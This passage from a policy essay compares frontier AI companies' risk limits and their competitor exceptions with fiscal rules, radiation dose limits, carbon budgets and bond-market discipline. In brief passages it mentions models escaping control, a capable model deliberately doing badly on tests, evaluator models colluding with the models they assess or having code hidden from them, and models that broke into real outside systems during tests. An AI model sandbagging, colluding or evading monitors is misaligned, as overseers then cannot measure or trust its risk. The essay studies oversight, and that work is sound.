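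That version is no longer in force. Anthropic's strictest commitments now apply only in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such arguments for their own highly capable models, it will match or exceed their reduction of risk, delaying if necessary. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

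When Anthropic judges that AI risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other developers, its Risk Report must explain the comparison and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. This is a real check, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

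In Barro's terms, these policies treat competition, a permanent condition, as a temporary emergency. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. If that pressure justifies an exception, the exception will apply nearly all the time.

### How two exceptions feed each other

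People usually defend competitor clauses by arguing that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first exists, because a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains nothing from another. Williams and colleagues doubt that this holds even for misuse. The terrorist may not know about the first model or may find it hard to use, and can do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

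The defence is much weaker for loss of control. If two companies each have a model with an independent 1 percent chance of escaping their control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent. The second company has almost doubled the risk, even though it matched the industry standard.

Meta's 2025 policy counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because an attacker could always use the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

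OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would be a good way to stop a downward spiral if companies had accurate information about each other, since two companies can't both be the safer one. But companies know far less about a rival's safeguards than about their own, and they have a motive to think badly of them. Suppose two companies each start with a risk of 0.5 percent a month. Each overestimates the other's risk by half, and each may raise its own to 90 percent of that estimate. Both could then go up to 0.675 percent, and higher still each time they repeated the comparison.

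| | A's monthly risk | B's monthly risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| A adjusts | 0.68% | 0.50% | 1.18% |
| B adjusts | 0.68% | 0.91% | 1.59% |
| A adjusts again | 1.23% | 0.91% | 2.14% |
| B adjusts again | 1.23% | 1.66% | 2.89% |

After two adjustments each, the total has almost tripled, and each company sincerely believed at every step that it was the more careful one. The spiral never begins in this example if they overestimate each other's risk by less than about 11 percent, but that accuracy is hard to achieve when nobody can measure such risks well. A simpler protection is to compare every increase with the original starting point. An extra 0.18 points might not count as a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, but an extra 1.89 points surely would.

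### Other limits with nothing to repay

Dose limits for radiation workers are very like a risk budget. Regulators assume that every dose adds to the lifetime risk of cancer, at roughly 5 percent per sievert for fatal cancer, and that a later year without exposure doesn't undo the added risk. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends at most 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. A worker who receives 40 in one year can therefore average only 15 over the other four. Similarly, an AI developer that had an unusually bad year early in its budget period could stay within its fixed total by taking less risk in the remaining years.

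Radiation limits have separate, higher allowances for emergencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance value is 500 millisieverts for saving lives or preventing a catastrophe, which implies an extra cancer risk of about 2.5 percent. Rescuers may exceed that value to save lives, but only if the benefit to others clearly outweighs the danger and they volunteer with an understanding of the risk. During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan raised its emergency limit from 100 to 250 millisieverts, then restored the old limit for almost all workers by the end of the year. Six workers received more than 250 millisieverts, and the highest dose was about 680.

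Nobody repays the dose afterwards. It stays on the worker's record, and under the agency's standards it normally doesn't bar the worker from further radiation work, although anyone who has received more than 200 millisieverts needs medical advice first. A limit can therefore have a workable exception even if nothing can be repaid later. This one works partly because it exposes only a small number of people, who agreed to it. An AI developer that uses an exception exposes everyone to the risk, including the citizens of countries that had no say.

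Carbon budgets are closer to debt. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) estimated that the world could emit 130 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2025 and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That was about three years of emissions, and the world has now used roughly two-thirds of it. The world could in principle exceed the budget and later remove carbon dioxide from the air. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, so reversing a tenth of a degree means removing about 220 billion tonnes. People currently remove around 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all by planting and managing forests.

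Even if temperatures came back down after an overshoot, some of the damage would remain. *Overconfidence in Climate Overshoot* (Schleussner et al., 2024) warns that seas would keep rising for centuries and that species lost during the overshoot would not return. It also suggests that the world may need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in case warming is worse than expected. Anyone who justifies an overshoot by promising to reverse it should have to show that the means of reversal exist. The same applies to an AI developer that releases a risky model and expects outside defences to catch up.

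Privacy budgets show what happens when a limit doesn't account for past use. Differential privacy adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about one person from the results. A number called epsilon measures the possible loss of privacy. Including one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^epsilon. When analysts use the same person's data repeatedly, the epsilons add up. The factor is 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 and nearly nine million at an epsilon of 16, which guarantees almost no privacy.

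Tang and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered Apple's system in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Each piece of data had an epsilon, a measure of privacy loss, of only 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses, and the allowance renewed daily. After a month, the theoretical limit was 480. Apple disputed the analysis, arguing among other things that the researchers shouldn't add up the losses from different kinds of data. Whatever the right total, the daily reset didn't take back anything Apple had already collected. An AI risk limit that restarted after each emergency would have the same flaw, and the total risk could keep rising without triggering a warning.

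### What a defensible exception would need

An exception for AI risk is easiest to defend if it meets these conditions:

- **It lowers the total risk after rivals respond.** The developer should have to show this with estimates for its rivals as well as itself. That a competitor exists, or is less careful, isn't enough.
- **The extra risk comes from a reserve.** Since nobody can repay risk later, the saving has to come first. With a total hazard budget of 0.54, three companies could plan to use 0.45 over the 18 months, or about 0.83 percent a month each. The remaining 0.09 would let each of them take an extra 1 percent a month for three months.
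- **Someone with no stake in the race approves it beforehand, for a fixed period.** Permission should lapse if the developer doesn't use it, as the German court required for borrowing.
- **It doesn't leave danger behind.** The developer should be able to withdraw whatever it builds or releases under the exception, which rules out publishing the weights of a dangerous model.
- **The record stays open.** Assessors should add the extra risk to the same running total and judge the next request against the original limit.

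Few of the existing exceptions come close.

| Exception | What triggers it | Who decides | Limit on the excess | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German debt brake | Disaster or emergency outside the state's control | Majority of all members of parliament | None fixed in advance | Repayment plan |
| OpenAI's clause | Rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The company | No "meaningful" rise in overall risk | None stated |
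| Anthropic's current policy | High industry-wide risk, with rivals' risk as part of the case for going ahead | Board and Trust, if rivals' risk plays a major role | No number | New Risk Report every three to six months |
| AI Futures Project's proposal | China accelerates | US government | No number | Limit can change again with new evidence |

The condition about rivals is the hardest to meet, because the developer asking for an exception may know little about what its competitors are doing. A reserve is more practical, and a government could require one without knowing what those competitors are doing. Its size would still be a political decision, and a legislature has a better claim than a company's board to make it, because the whole population would bear the risk and, unlike a rescue worker at a damaged reactor, could not refuse it.

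## Can anyone tell that the limit was exceeded?

Penalties and exceptions both depend on somebody noticing that a developer has exceeded its limit. When a government borrows too much, somebody eventually notices, because the borrowing leaves bonds and unpaid bills that statisticians can add up. If a developer runs excessive AI risk for a month and nothing goes wrong, there are no similar records to check.

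### How Greece's deficit grew from 3.7 to 15.4 percent

In the spring of 2009, the Greek government forecast a deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for the year, slightly over the EU's limit of 3 percent. A new government took office in October and raised the forecast to 12.5 percent within weeks. The figure rose twice more after the year ended.

| Date | Figure for the 2009 deficit | Multiple of the limit |
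|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7% (forecast) | 1.2 |
| October 2009 | 12.5% (forecast) | 4.2 |
| April 2010 | 13.6% (first count) | 4.5 |
| November 2010 | 15.4% (revised count) | 5.1 |

Some of the increase was real, since tax revenue fell during the year. But the European Commission's January 2010 report on Greek statistics also found badly kept accounts and political interference. The November revision came partly from counting more state-owned companies as part of the government. Later revisions have stayed within about half a percentage point of 15.4 percent.

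It therefore took almost eleven months after the end of the year to establish how large the breach was, and by then Greece had already needed a rescue. Although Eurostat had accepted the figure, Greek prosecutors accused Andreas Georgiou, the head of the statistics office, of inflating it. A court later convicted him of sending it to Eurostat without his board's approval. Still, the dispute over the figure was about money the government had or hadn't spent, so more evidence could help settle it.

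Some fiscal rules are harder to check because they depend on the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Economists can only estimate this gap, and they often revise their estimates years later.

### What a safe year proves

Suppose three companies each have a limit of 1 percent risk a month, as in the AI Futures Project's example, and a year passes without a catastrophe. That is 36 company-months. If each company took the full 1 percent, the chance of such a year was 0.99^36, or 0.70. If each took 3 percent, it was 0.97^36, or 0.33. A safe year is therefore only about twice as likely if the companies complied than if they took three times the permitted risk. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should still think there is about a one in three chance that the companies are in breach.

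| Time without a catastrophe | Chance of this at 1% a month | Chance of this at 3% a month | Shift in the odds toward compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.33 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.11 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 years and 1 month | 0.23 | 0.01 | 20 to 1 |

Strong evidence that the limit was exceeded takes about four years to build up, and by then the chance of a catastrophe would have reached 77 percent even if every company had stayed exactly at its limit.

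Every month without a catastrophe makes it look more likely that the companies are complying, even when they are taking three times the permitted risk. A breach of this size can therefore go undetected for years. Only a catastrophe would be evidence against them, and it would only triple the odds that they had exceeded the limit that month, because catastrophes can also happen to developers that comply.

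A regulator can make breaches visible by defining them in terms of estimates. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company exceeds the limit when the weighted average of its assessors' risk estimates does, which anyone with the estimates can check. But if the assessors underestimate the danger, the company could stay within the limit even if the actual risk is above it, and later events are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

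### What outside assessors can do now

Companies' own policies give assessors little to measure against. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks in December 2025 and gave every company less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17 percent. A company that copied the industry's best practice on every criterion would still score only 28 percent on this part, compared with 75 percent for governance. One explanation they suggest is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while researchers are still developing ways to analyse AI risk. The scores cover written commitments, so some companies may do better in practice.

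Anthropic publishes much more than most companies, but mostly in words rather than numbers. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes unknown "severe pervasive misalignment", in which a model widely pursues harmful aims without the company knowing, as "very unlikely". It also describes catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent and "somewhat likely" means 50 to 70 percent. If such a model would cause a catastrophe whenever nothing stopped it, the risk could be anywhere from 0.3 to 5 percent. A reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic was well under a 1 percent limit or far over it.

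METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This last doubt matters most for enforcement, because an assessment that would probably come out the same whether the risk was 1 percent or 3 percent is no more informative than a year without a catastrophe.

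That review was fairly light, since it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including internal data on training and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

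Access didn't remove the uncertainty either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's range for the research speed-up was about 1.3 to 3 times. The speed of research should be much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If well-informed assessors can't narrow the speed-up to within a factor of two, they are unlikely to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one.

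The same investigation led to the closest case so far to a disputed breach. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. A dispute like this can be settled, since better data on past progress would help, but assessors might still disagree about how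 dangerous a month without a catastrophe was, even if they had better data on it.

Risk ratings also change late, as the Greek deficit did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes how Anthropic marked down an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. But most errors in a risk estimate don't involve a missing safeguard that somebody can find. The February report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected that the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions meant the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

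Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She proposes that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that others can judge the investigators too. Anthropic's redactions show how hard publishing such evidence will be, because some of the most useful evidence about risk is also useful to competitors.

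### Averaging and indicators

Averaging several assessors' estimates helps when their errors are independent, but assessors read the same research and often know each other. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, averaging five estimates reduces the typical error by only about 13 percent, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only 16 percent. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The average of their forecasts would have been well below METR's eventual figure of about two.

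Whether a company has exceeded the limit can also depend on how the assessors' estimates are averaged. Suppose four assessors estimate a monthly risk of 0.1 percent and a fifth estimates 10 percent. The mean is 2.08 percent, about twice the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent, while the median is 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit. The mean makes sense if each assessor is equally likely to be right, but it lets one pessimist stop a company. The median would let a company ignore the only assessor who had noticed a danger. The people who choose the assessors, their weights and the formula may therefore have more influence than those who set the limit.

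Inspectors could use the measurable indicators that Campos and colleagues propose instead of arguing about probabilities every month, but only if a risk model links each indicator to harm. To limit loss of control, xAI's 2025 policy required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared companies' policies, found that xAI hadn't tied this threshold to any particular threat or safeguard. So although anyone could tell whether xAI had met the threshold, they couldn't tell from that how much danger remained.

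Even a well-chosen indicator can stop working. Developers may train models in ways that improve test scores without improving behaviour, and a test is no longer useful for comparing models once they all pass it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A risk model built on last year's tests may therefore fail just when a company is approaching its limit.

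### Letting AI systems estimate the risk

A regulator could use AI systems to monitor developers. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving several evaluator models read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently forecast the probability of specified disasters over periods of one to twelve months if the company carried on as planned. If the forecast probability was high, the regulator would intervene, most naturally by pausing development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for long enough.

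The questions would be as precise as the contracts on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without certain biological safeguards. The evaluators forecast the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause. Because such disasters are rare, Abaluck would first test the evaluators on more common events, such as release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents.

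Testing evaluators on common events is sensible, but it may not show whether they can estimate the risk of rare ones. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is 3 percent and an evaluator always forecasts 1 percent, its expected score is only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, worse than if it had forecast 3 percent. Abaluck reports a gap nearly forty times as large, about 0.015, between two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator could therefore have an excellent score and still miss every case in which the risk is three times a 1 percent limit.

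In Abaluck's own data from June 2026, the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than the best human forecasters. Inside information might close that gap, though nobody has shown this yet. Evaluators might also collude with the models they assess, or companies might hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck would use evaluator models from different developers, keep their identities secret from the companies and punish deliberate concealment, but concedes that probably nothing can entirely prevent models from hiding code from evaluators.

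The proposal also needs a way to combine different dangers. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest single risk, but then five independent risks of 0.9 percent would count as 0.9 percent, even though their combined risk is 4.4 percent. Abaluck mostly defers the question of where to set the threshold, but considers immediate action necessary if the risk of extinction within a year is above 10 percent. The AI Futures Project's example would allow three companies a combined risk of about 30 percent a year, although that figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

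*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that continually updates its risk estimate while an AI product is in use. The system predicts how the product will behave, measures how far the actual behaviour differs, and works out whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely cause. Each of these components has its own risk budget, and the system can restrict one that seems to be using too much. The paper proves that the total risk stays within budget under certain assumptions.

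CENTRY doesn't observe risk directly, so those assumptions leave the hardest part to people, who must decide how harmful each outcome would be and calibrate the system accordingly. It should work best for products that often fail in small ways, such as a medical tool that begins to make unusual recommendations. It would get very little information from a model that behaves normally until it causes a catastrophe.

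### Counting near misses

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month, they would have about 7 near misses in a year, while at 3 percent they would have about 22. An inspector who counted 18 could raise the odds of the higher risk by a factor of more than 200.

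Nobody knows the ratio. If it is really 60 to one, companies that keep to the limit will also have about 22 near misses a year. The ratio may change as models improve, because a more capable model might make fewer visible mistakes before a serious one.

Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, while the company was gathering material for METR. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.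 A less careful company might have stopped at three or never looked, and its record would have seemed better.

All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than four unrelated incidents would be. Near-miss reports are probably more useful for finding and fixing faults than for calculating a monthly risk. According to *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, oil companies investigate near misses to turn dangers they hadn't recorded into ones that managers have either accepted or planned for.

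### Is a rough estimate worth having?

Collman and colleagues, writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think AI companies have shown far more confidence than their evidence supports. They examined five policies dated between December 2023 and March 2025, which the companies have since revised. Under most of the policies, companies list foreseeable dangers and test for them, but none of the policies states how much risk would remain afterwards. A test also shows only the minimum a model can do, because users may get more out of it later and a capable model might deliberately do badly.

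The dangers missing from the list could make up most of the risk. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a company has overlooked a dangerous ability in its AI model, and that an overlooked ability leads to catastrophe one time in five. That alone is a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, not counting the dangers the company knows about.

Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid giving numbers because honest ones would look unacceptable. Companies do have that incentive, but METR's experience suggests a more innocent explanation as well, since assessors with no product to sell also struggle to narrow the range. Either way, Collman and colleagues recommend publishing an estimate, even if it is a guess, and improving it as knowledge grows. Critics can then say which part they think is wrong.

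Assessors can also use rough estimates to rank choices, even when the estimates can't show compliance. Suppose they put the risk of hosting a model at 0.5 percent and the risk of publishing its weights at 2 percent, but each figure may be off by a factor of five in either direction. The risk of hosting could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5 percent, so nobody knows whether it meets a 1 percent limit. But if the main uncertainty is how capable the model is, the same error affects both estimates, and hosting still carries about a quarter of the risk of publishing. Rankings are less reliable when the choices depend on different unknowns. For example, the danger of a pause may depend mostly on what rivals do, while the danger of continuing depends mostly on the company's own models.

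A regulator that still wants a limit has to allow for errors in the estimates. If estimates may be three times too low and the true risk must stay under 1 percent, the official limit has to be about 0.33 percent. Some safe developers would then have to slow down. The regulator could spare some of them by accepting higher estimates from developers that show their tests would have caught a larger risk. Anthropic would not have qualified in October, because METR's reviewers doubted that its tests would have done so, even though their best guess was that the risk was low.

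## How do bond markets discipline governments, and how well?

Lenders to governments also have to estimate a risk that may never materialise, that of not being fully repaid. Unlike most outside assessors, they lose money if they underestimate it, so they charge riskier governments higher interest. Economists call this pressure market discipline. It needs no regulator and starts before a government defaults, but it has often been weak for years and then become overwhelming within weeks.

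### How a bond puts a price on risk

A government bond is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. Suppose a government sells a ten-year bond for 100 and promises interest of 4 a year, plus the 100 at the end. A buyer at that price earns 4 percent a year, which is the bond's yield. Investors can resell the bond, and if buyers later want 5 percent, they will pay only about 92 for it. The government's payments on the old bond don't change, but it now has to promise 5 a year to sell a new bond for 100, since nobody would accept less when the old bonds yield 5 percent.

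Suppose a safe one-year loan pays 3 percent, and a government has a 2 percent chance of defaulting within the year. If lenders would lose everything in a default, they break even at a yield y where

0.98 × (1 + y) = 1.03

This gives a yield of 5.1 percent. If lenders would lose 45 percent, the average in past defaults, 3.9 percent is enough. Anyone who knows the yields and the likely loss can reverse the calculation to estimate how likely investors think a default is. Inflation hurts lenders even if the government pays in full, because the money buys less. If lenders expect prices to rise by an extra 1 percent a year, they want about one more percentage point of yield.

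Higher yields cost a government money only as it borrows again. Suppose it owes €1 trillion, an eighth of which falls due each year, and it borrows only to replace that. If yields rise by one percentage point and stay there, it pays an extra €1.25 billion a year on the first €125 billion of new bonds. After eight years it has replaced all its debt and pays an extra €10 billion a year. A finance minister can foresee this increase but may not care much about it if they expect to leave office in two years.

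### What market discipline requires

Lane (1993), in *Market Discipline*, gave four conditions for investors to prevent unsustainable borrowing:

- **Capital markets are open.** A government that can make its own banks buy its bonds doesn't have to offer a yield that reflects the risk.
- **Investors can easily find out what the borrower already owes.** People who lent to Greece in the spring of 2009 were relying on a deficit forecast about a quarter of the final figure.
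- **Nobody expects a bailout.** If investors think richer neighbours will pay, they charge for the neighbours' risk instead of the borrower's.
- **The borrower responds to market signals.** A high yield makes borrowing expensive, but someone still has to decide to borrow less.

The condition that investors expect no bailout is hard to meet just by promising not to provide one. If a large government's default would bring down the banks that hold its bonds, investors may reasonably expect a rescue even if the law forbids one.

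### Evidence from American states

American states are a good place to look for market discipline because they can't print money, and Congress refused to rescue the states that defaulted in the 1840s. In *Do Credit Markets Discipline Sovereign Borrowers?*, Bayoumi, Goldstein and Woglom (1995) studied 38 states from 1981 to 1990. State bonds rarely change hands and differ in their terms, so the economists used a survey in which 20 to 25 traders compared each state's bonds with similar ones from New Jersey. In December 1989, for example, the traders thought a 20-year Louisiana bond should yield 0.84 percentage points more than a Californian one.

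When a state's debt was at the average level, 2.3 percent of its annual output, another percentage point of debt raised the yield on its bonds by about 0.23 percentage points. At 3.7 percent of output, the increase was more than 0.35 points. In the study's preferred model, lenders would refuse to lend more once debt reached about 8.7 percent of output, though no state in the sample owed more than 7.1 percent and an alternative model had no such cutoff. States with the strictest constitutional limits on borrowing paid about half a point less than states with none, so investors seem to have valued fiscal rules too.

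These estimates are uncertain. The 0.23 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.43, and it falls to 0.04 points without a correction for the fact that states borrow less when borrowing is expensive. To make that correction, Bayoumi and colleagues used population figures to isolate differences in borrowing that had nothing to do with yields, which is reasonable but hard to check. They also left open how much states cut their borrowing in response to higher yields, so their evidence is stronger on whether investors charge for risk than on whether governments then borrow less.

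### The euro area before and after 2008

In 2007 Greece owed more than its annual GDP, yet it paid only about 0.3 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years. By early 2012 the gap was more than 25 percentage points.

De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, examined the gap between each country's ten-year yield and Germany's. They compared ten euro-area countries with fourteen that had their own currencies, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2011. The table gives the change in the gap when a country's debt rose by ten percentage points of GDP.

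| | 2000–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Euro-area countries | 0.03 points | 1.16 points |
| Countries with their own currencies | −0.02 points | 0.25 points |

Neither figure for 2000–2007 is statistically distinguishable from zero. For eight years, investors charged euro-area governments almost nothing for extra debt, and then charged them more than thirty times as much. Governments had little warning in the years when they could have adjusted cheaply.

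Much of the later increase also had little to do with debt. By the third quarter of 2011, yields in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain were about 5 percentage points higher than debt, growth and the other economic measures could explain. De Grauwe and Ji attribute most of the rise in Spain's yields to market sentiment, but in Greece, about 60 percent of the rise came from worsening economic conditions.

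### How investors can cause the default they fear

De Grauwe and Ji attribute the difference between the two groups to who controls the currency. Britain's central bank can always create pounds to pay holders of British bonds, though it may cause inflation by doing so. Spain has no such power over the euro. If enough investors fear that Spain can't pay, they sell its bonds and raise its borrowing costs. The government then has to cut spending or raise taxes, which deepens the recession, reduces tax revenue and makes default more likely.

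In their model, a government defaults if that would save it more than it would cost. Suppose defaulting would cost a government 5 percent of GDP in lost reputation. If investors expect it to repay, interest rates are low and defaulting would save it only 4 percent, so it repays. If they expect a default, interest rates rise and defaulting would save it 7 percent, so it defaults. So investors' expectations come true in both cases. A government with very little debt would repay whatever investors believed, and one with far too much would default whatever they believed. A panic can push only the governments in between into default.

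Panic is a serious problem for market discipline because investors can punish a government that borrowed moderately as much as a reckless one, and the punishment itself makes the government less able to pay. But part of De Grauwe and Ji's evidence for panic comes from attributing to sentiment whatever their economic measures can't explain, which could include hidden bank losses or a realistic fear that the euro would break up.

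Bocola and Dovis (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, looked for signs of panic in how long Italy borrowed for. A government that fears a sudden refusal to lend should sell longer-term bonds, so that less of its debt falls due at once. If the trouble is a weak economy, shorter-term borrowing is cheaper. Italy's debt became shorter during the crisis. Investors were also charging more for long-term lending, but the increase was too small to explain the change. They conclude that fear of such a refusal accounted for only about 13 percent of Italy's yield gap between 2008 and 2012.

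Their answer depends on Italy having managed its debt in a way that is close to optimal in the model. It also covers only one kind of panic, in which lenders suddenly refuse to refinance debt, and leaves out the slower spiral in which high interest rates add to debt year after year. *Was the European sovereign crisis self-fulfilling?* finds that both economic weakness and changes in market mood set off the crisis in five countries. Panic probably made matters worse, but nobody has settled by how much.

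Bocola and Dovis found another weakness in market discipline. In September 2012 the European Central Bank introduced a programme to buy governments' bonds without a stated limit. Italian yields fell by more than the end of the panic alone would explain. Investors may therefore have concluded that someone would rescue Italy, which would have given them less reason to watch its borrowing.

### Britain in 2022

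On 23 September 2022 the British government announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts, without saying how it would pay for them and without a forecast from its fiscal watchdog. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose from about 3.8 percent the day before to just over 5 percent on the morning of 28 September.

The Bank of England then offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term bonds a day until 14 October, and the yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank could have spent £65 billion but bought only £19.3 billion. On 3 October the government abandoned its plan to abolish the top rate of income tax, and on 14 October the prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed the finance minister. His successor reversed nearly all the remaining tax cuts three days later. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October, and by the end of the month the 30-year yield was below 4 percent.

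No fiscal rule has worked this fast, but investors' judgment of the budget explains only part of the rise in yields. Many pension funds had borrowed against their government bonds, and when prices fell they had to sell bonds to raise cash, which lowered prices further. Bank of England staff later estimated that this forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in prices. A central bank that controls the currency can prevent a forced default, but Britain still went through a damaging cycle of falling prices and forced sales.

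The British government was also reversing tax cuts that were only a few weeks old. Similarly, in April 2025 President Trump paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days after American bond yields jumped. Politicians can undo recent decisions quickly, but reducing a deficit built up over decades of spending promises and tax cuts is much harder.

### The United States in 2026

Investors gave governments little reason to limit their borrowing. Rich countries borrowed heavily after 2007, yet their long-term yields kept falling until the pandemic. Lustig (2026) reports in *Global bond markets. Marked to Market. Part I* that inflation-adjusted yields in Germany and the United States fell by two to three percentage points between the end of the financial crisis and the end of the pandemic. Minarik warned in 2024 that investors could react at any time, and that once they did, it would be too late.

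In August 2026, the yield on 30-year US bonds passed 5.3 percent, the highest since 2007, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026). Investors distinguished between governments. *Global Bond Markets Catch on Fire* (Brooks, 2026) found that expected long-term yields had risen most in Japan, followed by Britain, France and Italy, all of which have high debts. But inflation and companies' demand for capital also contributed, so the rise was not purely a reaction to public borrowing.

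The US Treasury responded by buying back some of its own long-term bonds. On 19 August it said it would increase these purchases from $2 billion to at least $4 billion at a time, and yields fell. Revell (2026) reports in *Treasury to buy back up to $6B in longer-term debt* that the Treasury announced a purchase of up to $6 billion on 9 September, but this time yields rose, with the ten-year yield passing 4.85 percent. The purchase was about 0.02 percent of the more than $30 trillion the government owed investors. Buybacks also don't reduce the total, because the Treasury borrows to pay for them.

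By early October the ten-year yield was close to 5.3 percent, up from about 4.5 percent in July. Dillian's opinion column *The Bond Market Doesn't Trust the Treasury* (2026) complained that the administration was looking for ways to lower yields instead of discussing spending cuts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Treasury’s Buyback Surprise Says About the Bond Market* (2026) had already judged in August that such measures were unlikely to last without a marked slowdown in the economy or a change of policy, which it also thought unlikely. Investors had raised the price of borrowing, but the government's first response was to try to lower that price rather than borrow less, so Lane's last condition was not being met.

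### Why Europe wanted rules as well

Europe's leaders had doubts about market discipline long before the euro existed. In 1989 a committee under Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, published a plan for a single currency. The Delors Report accepted that investors could exert some pressure on governments, but expected it to be "either too slow and weak or too sudden and disruptive". It therefore recommended binding limits on deficits. The Maastricht Treaty set these limits, added one on debt, and banned bailouts.

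The report's prediction was accurate, since investors barely reacted to government debt before 2008 and then reacted sharply. The limits did not make up for this, because governments often broke them and other euro-area countries lent Greece money in 2010 despite the ban on bailouts.

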